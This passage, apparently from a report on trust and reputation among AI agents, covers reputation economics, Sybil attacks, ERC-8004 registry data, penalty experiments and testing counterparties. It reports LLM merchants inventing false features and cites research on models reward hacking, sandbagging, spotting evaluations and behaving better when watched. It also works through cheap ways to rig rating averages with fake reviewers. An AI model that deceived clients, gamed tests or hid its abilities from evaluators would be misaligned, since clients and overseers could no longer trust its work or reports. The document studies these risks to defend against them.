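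Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that under these conditions a selfish seller eventually loses its reputation, meaning that the probability buyers assign to its being the committed type falls to zero. Wolitzky explains that the seller may cheat only rarely but never stops for good, so the results slowly reveal that it is selfish.

This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's result, which concerns the seller's total profit as valued at the start. A patient seller may keep its good reputation for a very long time before losing it. But a client that meets the reviewer late in the reviewer's career can't assume the early incentives still apply.

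In some models of reputation, a seller's reputation can last if buyers always think there is a small chance that someone new has taken over the seller. An operator's freedom to swap AI models makes old evidence less useful to clients, but in these reputation models it also gives the seller a continuing reason to prove itself.

Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which buyers can see only the last few periods of a seller's record. After each lapse, a selfish seller behaves well most of the time while trust slowly recovers. Once the lapse is too old for buyers to see, the seller always cheats again, so it is most dangerous to buyers when its visible record is clean.

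### Honest agents that protect their record

The desire for a good name can also make an honest agent do worse work. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described such a case in 2003. A car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done before, but not what those cars needed.

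Suppose customers think there is a 20% chance that a mechanic is bad. If good mechanics do the right repair, one engine replacement raises that chance to 33% and a second raises it to 50%. Suppose also that nobody visits a mechanic once the chance reaches 50%. A good mechanic at 33% whose next customer needs an engine would then lose all his future customers by replacing it, but a tune-up would prove that he is good. If he cares enough about future business, he does the tune-up.

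Customers anticipate this. At 33%, they expect a good mechanic to do a tune-up and a bad one to replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either repair is right only half the time, so customers stay away at 33% as well. A mechanic at 20% would then lose all his customers after one engine replacement, so the same argument applies to him. Customers avoid him too, although he wants to help and they would gain if he did.

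A reviewer that sells full legal checks has the same problem if clients can see how often it recommends a check but not how often a contract needed one. Limiting how much history clients can see may not help. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* extends the mechanic model. According to its abstract, the market still fails when customers see only recent repairs, if the period they can see is long and the mechanic is patient.

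### Names that cost nothing

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer cannot change its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. It describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse and then another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

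In one model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anybody who cheated in the previous round. A cheat can escape this punishment if new names are free, by coming back as a newcomer.

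Players can deter others from cheating and then changing their names by treating newcomers worse. Newcomers always cooperate, but established players cheat them with some probability *q*. A newcomer then expects to earn 1.9*q* less than an established player in its first round. A player that cheats and changes its name gains 1 now, but has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, when it would be treated as a newcomer. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if 0.9 × 1.9*q* is at least 1, so *q* has to be at least about 58%.

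The average payoff is then about 0.95 per round instead of 1. The loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better when there are many players and occasional mistakes. For instance, a rule that punished everybody after a single defection would work in theory, but one mistake would end cooperation for good. Starting newcomers with small transactions is less efficient than dues, because dues at least go to another player.

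An explicit entry fee would avoid mistreating newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating and re-entering may exclude poor ones. Suppose cheating is worth 1 to everybody, a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 to a poor player, and rich players mind losing money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee would have to be at least 100 to deter the rich, and poor players would not pay that.

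Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community. The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without seeing it by using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It would then know that a person had a pseudonym but not which one. The intermediary must recognise a person who comes back for a second pseudonym, and this is harder with software because it would have to tell whether two programs belong to the same operator.

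### Evidence from eBay

Reputation affects what people will pay. In an experiment that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for those sold under his usual name. The dealer and the goods were the same, so the difference must have come from the name. This is evidence that buyers value reputation, but it doesn't show that reputation makes sellers honest, and it comes from a single dealer in cheap goods.

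In a smaller test, one or two negative comments made no difference to what buyers would pay a fairly new seller. But two earlier studies that Friedman and Resnick cite found that negative comments lowered prices, at least for some products, while positive ones had no clear effect. Newcomers to eBay were also at a disadvantage as buyers, since a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods but send them to an established buyer at once.

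Ratings tend to be higher than the service deserves. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments when a trade deserved them, apparently because users feared retaliation. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden later found that ratings in an online labour market became inflated over time. Clients did not want to harm workers, so they gave above-average ratings, which raised the average that the next client had to exceed.

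A good record is much less informative when clients leave many errors unreported. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be the careful one, which is wrong 5% of the time, or the one that is wrong 60% of the time. If clients reported every error, 20 jobs without a complaint would make it practically certain that the reviewer was the careful one. If they reported one error in ten, the probability would be only about 76%.

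### Cheating and starting again

A selfish operator can treat its good name as something to cash in. Suppose the name brings a profit of 1 per period and the operator's discount factor is 0.95. The name is then worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

If cheating meant leaving the market permanently, the operator would cheat only for a gain of more than 20. But suppose it can build an equally good reputation in ten periods, during which it earns nothing. Its future profits after cheating would then be worth 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or about 12, so it would lose only about 8 by cheating. If rebuilding took two periods, it would lose less than 2.

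*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this choice in a more detailed model, with AI agents on blockchains as the main application. An agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the amount of evidence behind that rating, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of what clients have entrusted to it and continues with a worse reputation.

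A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also brings in more business, and so more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues compare these effects when reputations change slowly. They find that without a deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if the share of entrusted money the agent can steal exceeds its fee rate divided by one minus the discount factor.

In their standard example, the agent can steal 70% and earns a fee of 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fee rate divided by 0.05 is 120%, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figure is 60%, and a better reputation makes it more tempting. The discount factor is lower for agents whose clients arrive less often, so clients have more reason to worry about a well-known agent that seldom gets work. (Growing temptation does not mean that cheating already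 pays.)

An agent that cheats may not need a new name to protect its reputation. If each rating moves its average by only 1%, a single theft barely affects a long record. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally more attractive when an agent can keep its damaged name than when it must start again with almost no reputation. A marketplace may therefore deter theft less by giving the thief one bad rating than by making it start over.

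An agent can also post a stake, a bond in proportion to the business it handles. A larger stake leaves less to gain from cheating. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, if tying up money costs 3% per period, a stake of more than about 14% of the entrusted money is enough to stop the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation.

But stakes also make honest work less profitable. If tying up money costs more than one minus the discount factor, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business. In the limiting case that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly, a larger stake never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat, but they assume that the cost of the stake is always less than the fee.

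Honest agents also work less hard when the stake is larger, because extra business earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. In their model, cheating always leads to the penalty, but in practice stakes, like other bonds, fail when nobody notices the cheating.

### One operator with many names

An operator that can create new names for free can also use many of them at once and pose as many independent parties, which is called a Sybil attack. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list it among three threats to reputation systems, along with starting afresh and careless or dishonest feedback. For example, a reviewer with no clients could have twenty fake ones praise its work. Their twenty opinions provide no more evidence than one, but a planner that sees only the names can't tell that they all come from the same operator.

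John Douceur, who introduced the term "Sybil attack" in 2002, argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. One possible defence makes each identity solve a computational puzzle. But Gupta, Saia and Young point out in *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* that earlier defences of this kind required honest participants to use computing power in proportion to what the attacker used.

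A formula for combining ratings can't prevent manipulation through fake identities if it treats all names alike. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this in 2005 for symmetric scores, which depend on who rated whom and how, but not on which names are involved. Suppose the best reviewer in a marketplace has praise from 50 clients, who have ratings of their own. An attacker can create a fake copy of every participant and have the copies rate one another exactly as the originals did. The best reviewer and its copy then have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric formula must give them the same score.

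Scores can resist the attack if they start from somebody the planner already trusts. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a maximum-flow scheme that treats recommendations like pipes of limited width. An agent's score is the amount of trust that can flow to it from the planner. If the only recommendation from a real participant to the attacker's network has a width of 2, none of the attacker's identities can score more than 2, even if the attacker creates a thousand that all praise one another. But all thousand could score 2, so the planner should not count them as separate recommendations.

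Later work has sought stronger guarantees. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) sets out stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, where fake identities can report work that never took place. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a provable guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. It compares the usual patchwork of defences to cryptography before it had a mathematical basis.

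A score that starts from the planner's own contacts is of little use to a planner with no contacts in the marketplace. The maximum-flow scheme also gives zero to an honest reviewer that nobody has recommended, the same score as a fake without connections, so the planner would reject the honest reviewer.

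## Reputation systems for AI agents

A planner with no contacts in a marketplace could still look up what strangers have said about the reviewer. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping such records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common, so no single company can quietly change it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard as an extension of A2A for agents from different organisations that have no prior reason to trust one another. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

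### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file stored elsewhere, where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. Owners can sell these tokens, and since ratings attach to the agent's number, a buyer also gets the agent's existing ratings.

The Reputation Registry lets any blockchain address rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with up to two labels that the reviewer makes up, such as "uptime". A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. Reviewers can attach evidence, such as proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it.

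The 2025 draft was stricter. When an agent accepted a client's task, it also authorised that client to rate it, and only authorised clients could do so. This would have made slander harder, but an operator could still have authorised fake clients of its own.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might redo the job after putting up money that it would lose for a false report, or check a cryptographic proof of how the agent produced its answer. De Rossi and colleagues wanted stronger checks for high-stakes tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, than for low-stakes ones, such as ordering a pizza. As of mid-May 2026, the registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains with the most ERC-8004 activity.

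### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation entry on those three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
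| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but few listed a service. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on that chain, shared one stock description of a trading agent. Even the 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high as estimates of working agents, because an owner can list a service that does not work.

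An empty entry is not necessarily a sign of fraud, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. Nookplot, for example, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. But a planner would greatly overestimate how many reviewers it could choose from if it relied on the number of registrations.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues argue that an agent's average rating is a usable signal only under four conditions, none of which held. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must come from a real transaction, and manipulating the score must be unprofitable.

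Reviewers used the rating number to record different things. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Comparing only ratings with the same label doesn't solve this. On Ethereum, the middle half of the ratings labelled "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

A single rating could also move an average to any target. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker adds one more rating, *v*. The new mean is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to the attacker's target *t* and solving for *v* gives

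*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9), and the registry accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The size of the rating needed grows only in proportion to the number of existing ratings, so no realistic amount of honest feedback would protect the agent.

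Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick but not all manipulation. Raising the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would then take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one. Pulling the most-rated agent below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, costing about 46 cents at Base prices.

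Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain had no evidence of a transaction, neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402, a payment system for agents, uses. Only 6.2% had. Claiming a proof of payment was no sign of honesty, since flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with such claims on Base, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

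Manipulation was also cheap compared with the payments agents received. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one fake rating. These sums are tiny, though, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone had lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

### How the study identified fake reviewers

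A new blockchain address needs currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back to its origin and flagged reviewers whose funding came from the same address. They excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), because unrelated people may use the same one.

This method can flag innocent reviewers. Customers of a currency exchange may all receive their first funds from the same address, and the rule as stated excludes smart contracts but not an exchange's ordinary address. A company might also fund addresses for its staff. Even reviewers controlled by one party may be honest, for example if a monitoring service tests agents from several addresses.

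It can also miss fake reviewers, because an operator can fund each address from a different source or use a smart contract. In a separate analysis, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 reviewers on Base to one operator that had funded them through a contract. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never did anything again.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but some patterns are hard to explain as honest reviewing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Independent clients are unlikely to have averaged over a thousand ratings each.

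Fake ratings raised agents' scores on one blockchain and lowered them on another. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by about 9 points. On Base, they made little difference to the median score, but removing them left only about 3,800 of the 51,000 registered agents with any rating.

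### Filtering the ratings

De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services outside the blockchain to do the scoring, and never meant anyone to use the raw average. According to the specification of the deployed version, unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and the summary function requires callers to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to count. One extreme rating can ruin the overall average, but it doesn't affect a planner that leaves that reviewer off the list.

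The planner then needs to know which reviewers to trust, but as a newcomer it doesn't. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-rating services the designers expected do not exist yet, and that any scoring service has to work with the same unverified ratings. The registry's openness did help by letting outsiders carry out this study. A company that kept its ratings private could hide the same problems.

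Xiong and colleagues recommend fixing a scale for each label, using the median rating instead of the mean, limiting how much one reviewer can count (one had rated the same agent 1,181 times), and requiring proof of a transaction. Each measure would help, but none is enough without a way to recognise fake reviewers. The average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so five fake ones, costing a total of just over a cent, could control its median. Requiring a payment would add little to that cost if the fake reviewers paid an agent run by the same operator, who would get the money back.

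### Whether an agent can have a reputation

Even honest ratings may not describe the agent the planner is about to hire. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model, though the agent's behaviour may depend heavily on that model.

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) turn this objection into a general argument that reputation cannot work for LLM agents. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on and argue that LLM agents meet none of them.

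| What reputation needs | Why LLM agents lack it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A persistent identity | An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory under the same name |
| Continuity of behaviour | New instructions can change an agent's character, and long conversations can make it drift |
| Repeated dealings | The agent at the next meeting may be a different one with the same name |
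| Behaviour that others can observe | An agent may behave well when watched and differently elsewhere |
| Memory | Using a model does not change it, and an operator can wipe or edit its stored notes |
| Sensitivity to punishment | An agent that does not suffer or remember a penalty has no reason to avoid the next one |
| Costly identities | Copying an agent under a new name costs almost nothing |
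| Learning from the punishment of others | Agents do not normally see what happened to other agents |

Hu and colleagues trace these failures to four features of LLM agents. An agent is made of replaceable parts, it has no fixed character, its memory is separate from the model, and anyone who has the parts can copy it. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose personalities may not remember what the others did. They note that courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases.

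They also argue that a reputation system can harm clients by giving them false confidence. An agent could complete thousands of easy jobs in a few hours to build an excellent record, then cheat on one valuable contract. Somebody could also query a trusted agent many times, train a copy on its answers, alter the copy, and offer it to clients who recognise the original's style.

The argument about identity is strong, and Vaid's experiments, in which instructions and memory changed how often the same model cheated, support it. But some of the other conditions seem too strict. Hu and colleagues argue that all eight conditions ultimately depend on having a body that persists and can suffer. In the chain-store game, reputation works because whoever decides how the chain behaves will earn less after giving in. The chain itself does not have to suffer or be a person.

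They answer several objections. Companies have reputations without bodies, they say, but the people behind a company lose money or jobs when its reputation suffers. They argue that marketplace ratings work for ordinary goods because the goods don't change without notice and somebody is liable for defects. Safer models would have steadier characters, but operators could still swap or copy them. Models that kept learning from experience would remember penalties but would also change more. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person or restore an earlier version of one.

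### Attaching the score to the principal

If a company's reputation works because the people behind it have something to lose, an agent's reputation could work through its operator. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and collects the fees. If bad ratings reduce its income, it has a reason to keep the agent honest, even if the agent remembers nothing.

Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They think it will stop working as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top of a long chain takes the blame for things they hardly understand or control. An agent may even have no principal, for example if its owner has abandoned it or it earns enough to pay for its own computing.

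Long chains of delegation seem a weaker objection than agents without principals. A building contractor doesn't control everything its subcontractors do, but it will choose them more carefully if it has to answer for their work. The operator at the top of a chain can likewise refuse to delegate to agents whose records it can't check. When an agent has no principal, nobody stands to lose future income if it behaves badly, so the planner would need some other protection or should turn the agent down.

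A score for the operator also gives less information about any one agent. Suppose an operator runs ten reviewers that are each right 95% of the time, and then moves one of them to a model that is right 40% of the time to save money. The operator's overall score falls only to 89.5%, because it averages the weak reviewer's errors over all ten agents. That is still well above the 71% that the planner needs, so the planner might accept the weak reviewer.

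It would make sense to keep separate records of an agent's capability and its honesty. A capability record belongs to a specific combination of model, instructions and tools, and should count for less when any of them changes. An honesty record belongs mainly to the operator, who decides whether cheating is worthwhile. Keeping an honesty record requires credentials that tie each agent to an operator who can't easily take a new name. ERC-8004 doesn't provide these credentials, since anybody can create an address and agents can change hands.

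### Whether penalties change what an agent does

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents respond to a loss of reputation. In simulated markets built from real product catalogues, 30 LLM merchants wrote competing listings and could win sales by inventing features. When competition was strong, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though they had been instructed to be honest.

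The platform in the simulation can't check the listings and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round it lowers a merchant's rating by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform tolerates, and *r* is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1. The constant *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher it is for highly rated merchants.

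If satisfied buyers complain by mistake 5% of the time and the platform tolerates complaints from 7.5% of buyers, an honest merchant loses nothing. A merchant with complaints from 17.5% of buyers is 10 percentage points over the limit. With λ at 3.6, the value that Yang and colleagues derive, it loses 0.1*c* if its rating is near zero and 0.46*c* if its rating is perfect. The penalty rises with the rating because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each complaint represents more deception.

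In the simulation, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule but lost between 4% and 11% of them under five other penalty rules. Buyers were also better off under this rule than under the other five, partly because dishonest merchants sold less as their ratings fell.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues responded to a fall in a merchant's rating by adding a short instruction to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The instruction didn't mention honesty. When it was kept for the rest of the run, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note added at the same times had no effect. Without lasting memory, merchants started inventing features again once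 their ratings recovered.

This result partly supports Hu and colleagues, because the agents did not respond to punishment on their own. But a short note made them respond, and an operator losing sales would have a reason to add one. A platform generally cannot add a note to someone else's agent.

The method depends on complaints, and Yang and colleagues found that it fails when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This makes it less promising for contract review, where clients seldom notice errors. Only real buyers complained in the simulation, so it doesn't show what would happen if rivals filed false complaints.

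### Experiments on cooperation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reputation made a large difference to cooperation. The researchers placed 20 agents running GPT-4o mini in three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent could keep money it had promised to share. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, scored it between −1 and 1, and decided whether to deal with it again. It could also gossip about its partner to other agents. The table gives the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

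| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little to reputation. About 90% of it was positive, so it may have been a poor way to warn others about cheats.

Hu and colleagues reply that this experiment assumed away the problem, since its agents kept the same names and configurations throughout and nobody tried to manipulate the ratings. This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence about open marketplaces, but in making it they concede that LLM agents can sustain cooperation through reputation when their identities are stable. The agents with reputations also had to assess their own standing after each meeting, and some of the improvement may have come from this reminder rather than from fear of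 losing partners.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from six newer models in *CoopEval*. They used four games in which players gain by cheating, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all the models cheated when they played only once. They then tested four remedies: playing repeatedly with the same partner, playing with changing partners whose histories were visible, letting a trusted mediator choose the moves, and signing contracts that moved money between players based on their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation also developed between fixed partners, but it dropped sharply when partners changed.

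The results may differ because Ren and colleagues let agents avoid partners they disliked, while Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners. An agent that must play with a known cheat can punish it only by cheating in return, which makes its own record look worse. Observers can tell this punishment from ordinary cheating only if they also see the partner's earlier record. Tewolde and colleagues explain that, in theory, such longer histories can help sustain cooperation because they let players punish those who fail to punish cheats. A planner choosing from a directory can refuse to hire a known cheat, so in this respect its situation is closer to Ren and colleagues' experiment.

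### Pooling experience of agents and tools

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a working system in which agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn limits the effect of each rating and reports how much evidence supports a score.

Cairn starts every newcomer with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the first real rating is the worst possible, the share of successes falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Cairn then gives this result a weight of only *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the number of full ratings, and gives the rest of the weight to a neutral score of 0.5. After one rating the score is

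¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × ½ ≈ 0.46.

One hostile rating moves the score from 0.50 to 0.46, but it can move ERC-8004's raw average to any value. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so ratings of an old version of an agent soon count for little. However, the formula limits the effect of each rating, not of each person, so one person could raise a newcomer's score to about 0.90 with twenty perfect ratings from fake clients.

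Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with dishonest agents. It detected 95% of agents that gave correct answers for a while and then switched to wrong ones. It also worked despite malicious reviewers as long as they were a minority, but as their numbers approached those of the honest reviewers, it began to rate nearly all the honest agents as dishonest. The registry data suggest that fake reviewers can easily become a majority where new addresses are almost free.

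They also used Cairn's scoring guidelines to rate 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model scored three comments by each agent. The scores had almost no correlation with the agents' "karma", the site's own measure of approval. Median karma was 117 for low-scoring agents and 116 for high-scoring ones. A second model largely agreed with the first, but both judged only the text, so they might well miss a fluent summary that gets a clause wrong.

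A record of good comments, or even of good work, is also weaker evidence when the next job is different. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each kind of task and giving more weight to results that experts have checked. In their example, one agent has fixed 500 software bugs with a 92% success rate according to automatic tests, and another has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. They would choose the second agent for a new security audit. They have not tested the proposal, and splitting the evidence leaves fewer results in each record.

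Clients who rely on a reputation system too strictly can also deprive it of evidence. In one of Cairn's simulations, the system identified liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, and nearly as well when they merely favoured partners with higher scores. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score and level of confidence, the system's result fell from 1.00 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means that it identifies every liar and mislabels nobody else. This happened because agents without a good record no longer got work that could provide evidence about them. A marketplace can avoid this by occasionally giving such agents a small job, preferably one whose result it can check.

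## Testing a counterparty

The planner can test the reviewer directly instead of relying on other people's ratings. Mittal proposes a "challenge", in which the caller first sends a task whose answer it already knows. Here, the planner could send an old contract that the company's lawyer has already summarised.

### What a pass or a failure shows

If the reviewer summarises the old contract correctly, it was able to do that task on that occasion. The main exception is an agent that finds the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the real setting. If the lawyer's summary is on the web, the reviewer may have looked it up.

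Agents also break the rules of tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts cases in which models, without being prompted to cheat, did something a test prohibited. The counts are lower bounds because the automated monitor that checks the records may miss some cases. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. A pass is therefore good evidence of capability only if the planner has made sure the agent could not access the answer.

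A failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may have worded the request badly or left out a tool the agent needed. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks involving external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A planner that knows the reviewer only from a directory entry is more likely to make such mistakes.

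An agent may also be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models sometimes did this when a high score seemed likely to count against them. A reviewer that wants the job has no reason to fail a summarising test, but it might have a reason to fail a test of recognising trade secrets if the planner would refuse to show confidential contracts to an agent that could recognise them. The planner should therefore be most suspicious when the reviewer fails a test for an ability the planner would rather it did not have.

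Sandbagging and faking good behaviour both require the agent to notice the test, and current models often do. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that the best models of the time could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing, reports that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were in a test, so a clean result may overstate how well an agent behaves in real use.

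### How many challenges are enough

Let *f* be the share of such contracts that the reviewer gets wrong. If its errors are independent, it passes *n* challenges in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, it would pass 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if the observed result would have less than a 5% chance under it, so 300 clean challenges support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* clean challenges rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

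The number of challenges the planner needs depends on its break-even probability, which was 71% or 96% in the earlier examples.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean challenges needed |
|---|---|
| 29% (a bad summary costs 10) | 9 |
| 3.8% (a bad summary costs 100) | 77 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error changes the result noticeably. With one failure in 300, the planner can rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%.

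The planner could use fewer challenges if it assumed more about reviewers. Earlier it supposed that half of all reviewers are careful and right 95% of the time, and that the rest are right 40% of the time. If so, passing five challenges raises the probability that a reviewer is careful from 50% to almost 99%. But a reviewer that is right 70% of the time, a type the planner left out, would also pass all five about 17% of the time.

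These figures apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose the 300 challenges are short contracts, but one real contract in ten is long and the reviewer gets half of the long ones wrong. It will then fail on at least 5% of real jobs, five times the limit that the test seemed to establish. Near-copies of one contract also make a poor test, because a model that reads a certain kind of clause correctly or incorrectly in one copy will probably do the same in the rest.

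Challenges also take a lot of work to prepare, because somebody has to know the right answers. If a lawyer needs half an hour for each contract, 300 contracts take 150 hours. The planner might try to save this work by giving each contract to several other agents and treating the majority answer as correct. Mittal warns that this helps little, since agents with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs, and a large majority can be confidently wrong. One trusted tester could reduce the total work by doing it once and publishing the result as a certificate.

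### Being right once and being right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much a single try can overstate a model's reliability. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five passed 86% of the groups on average, and the weakest of them passed 80.5%.

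All five models solved every group at least once when they had several tries, so they failed tasks because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points, and it was very large for some models outside these five.

The failure rates themselves do not apply to contract review. Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were to questions about visual perception, and every task took a single exchange, while an agent's work involves many steps.

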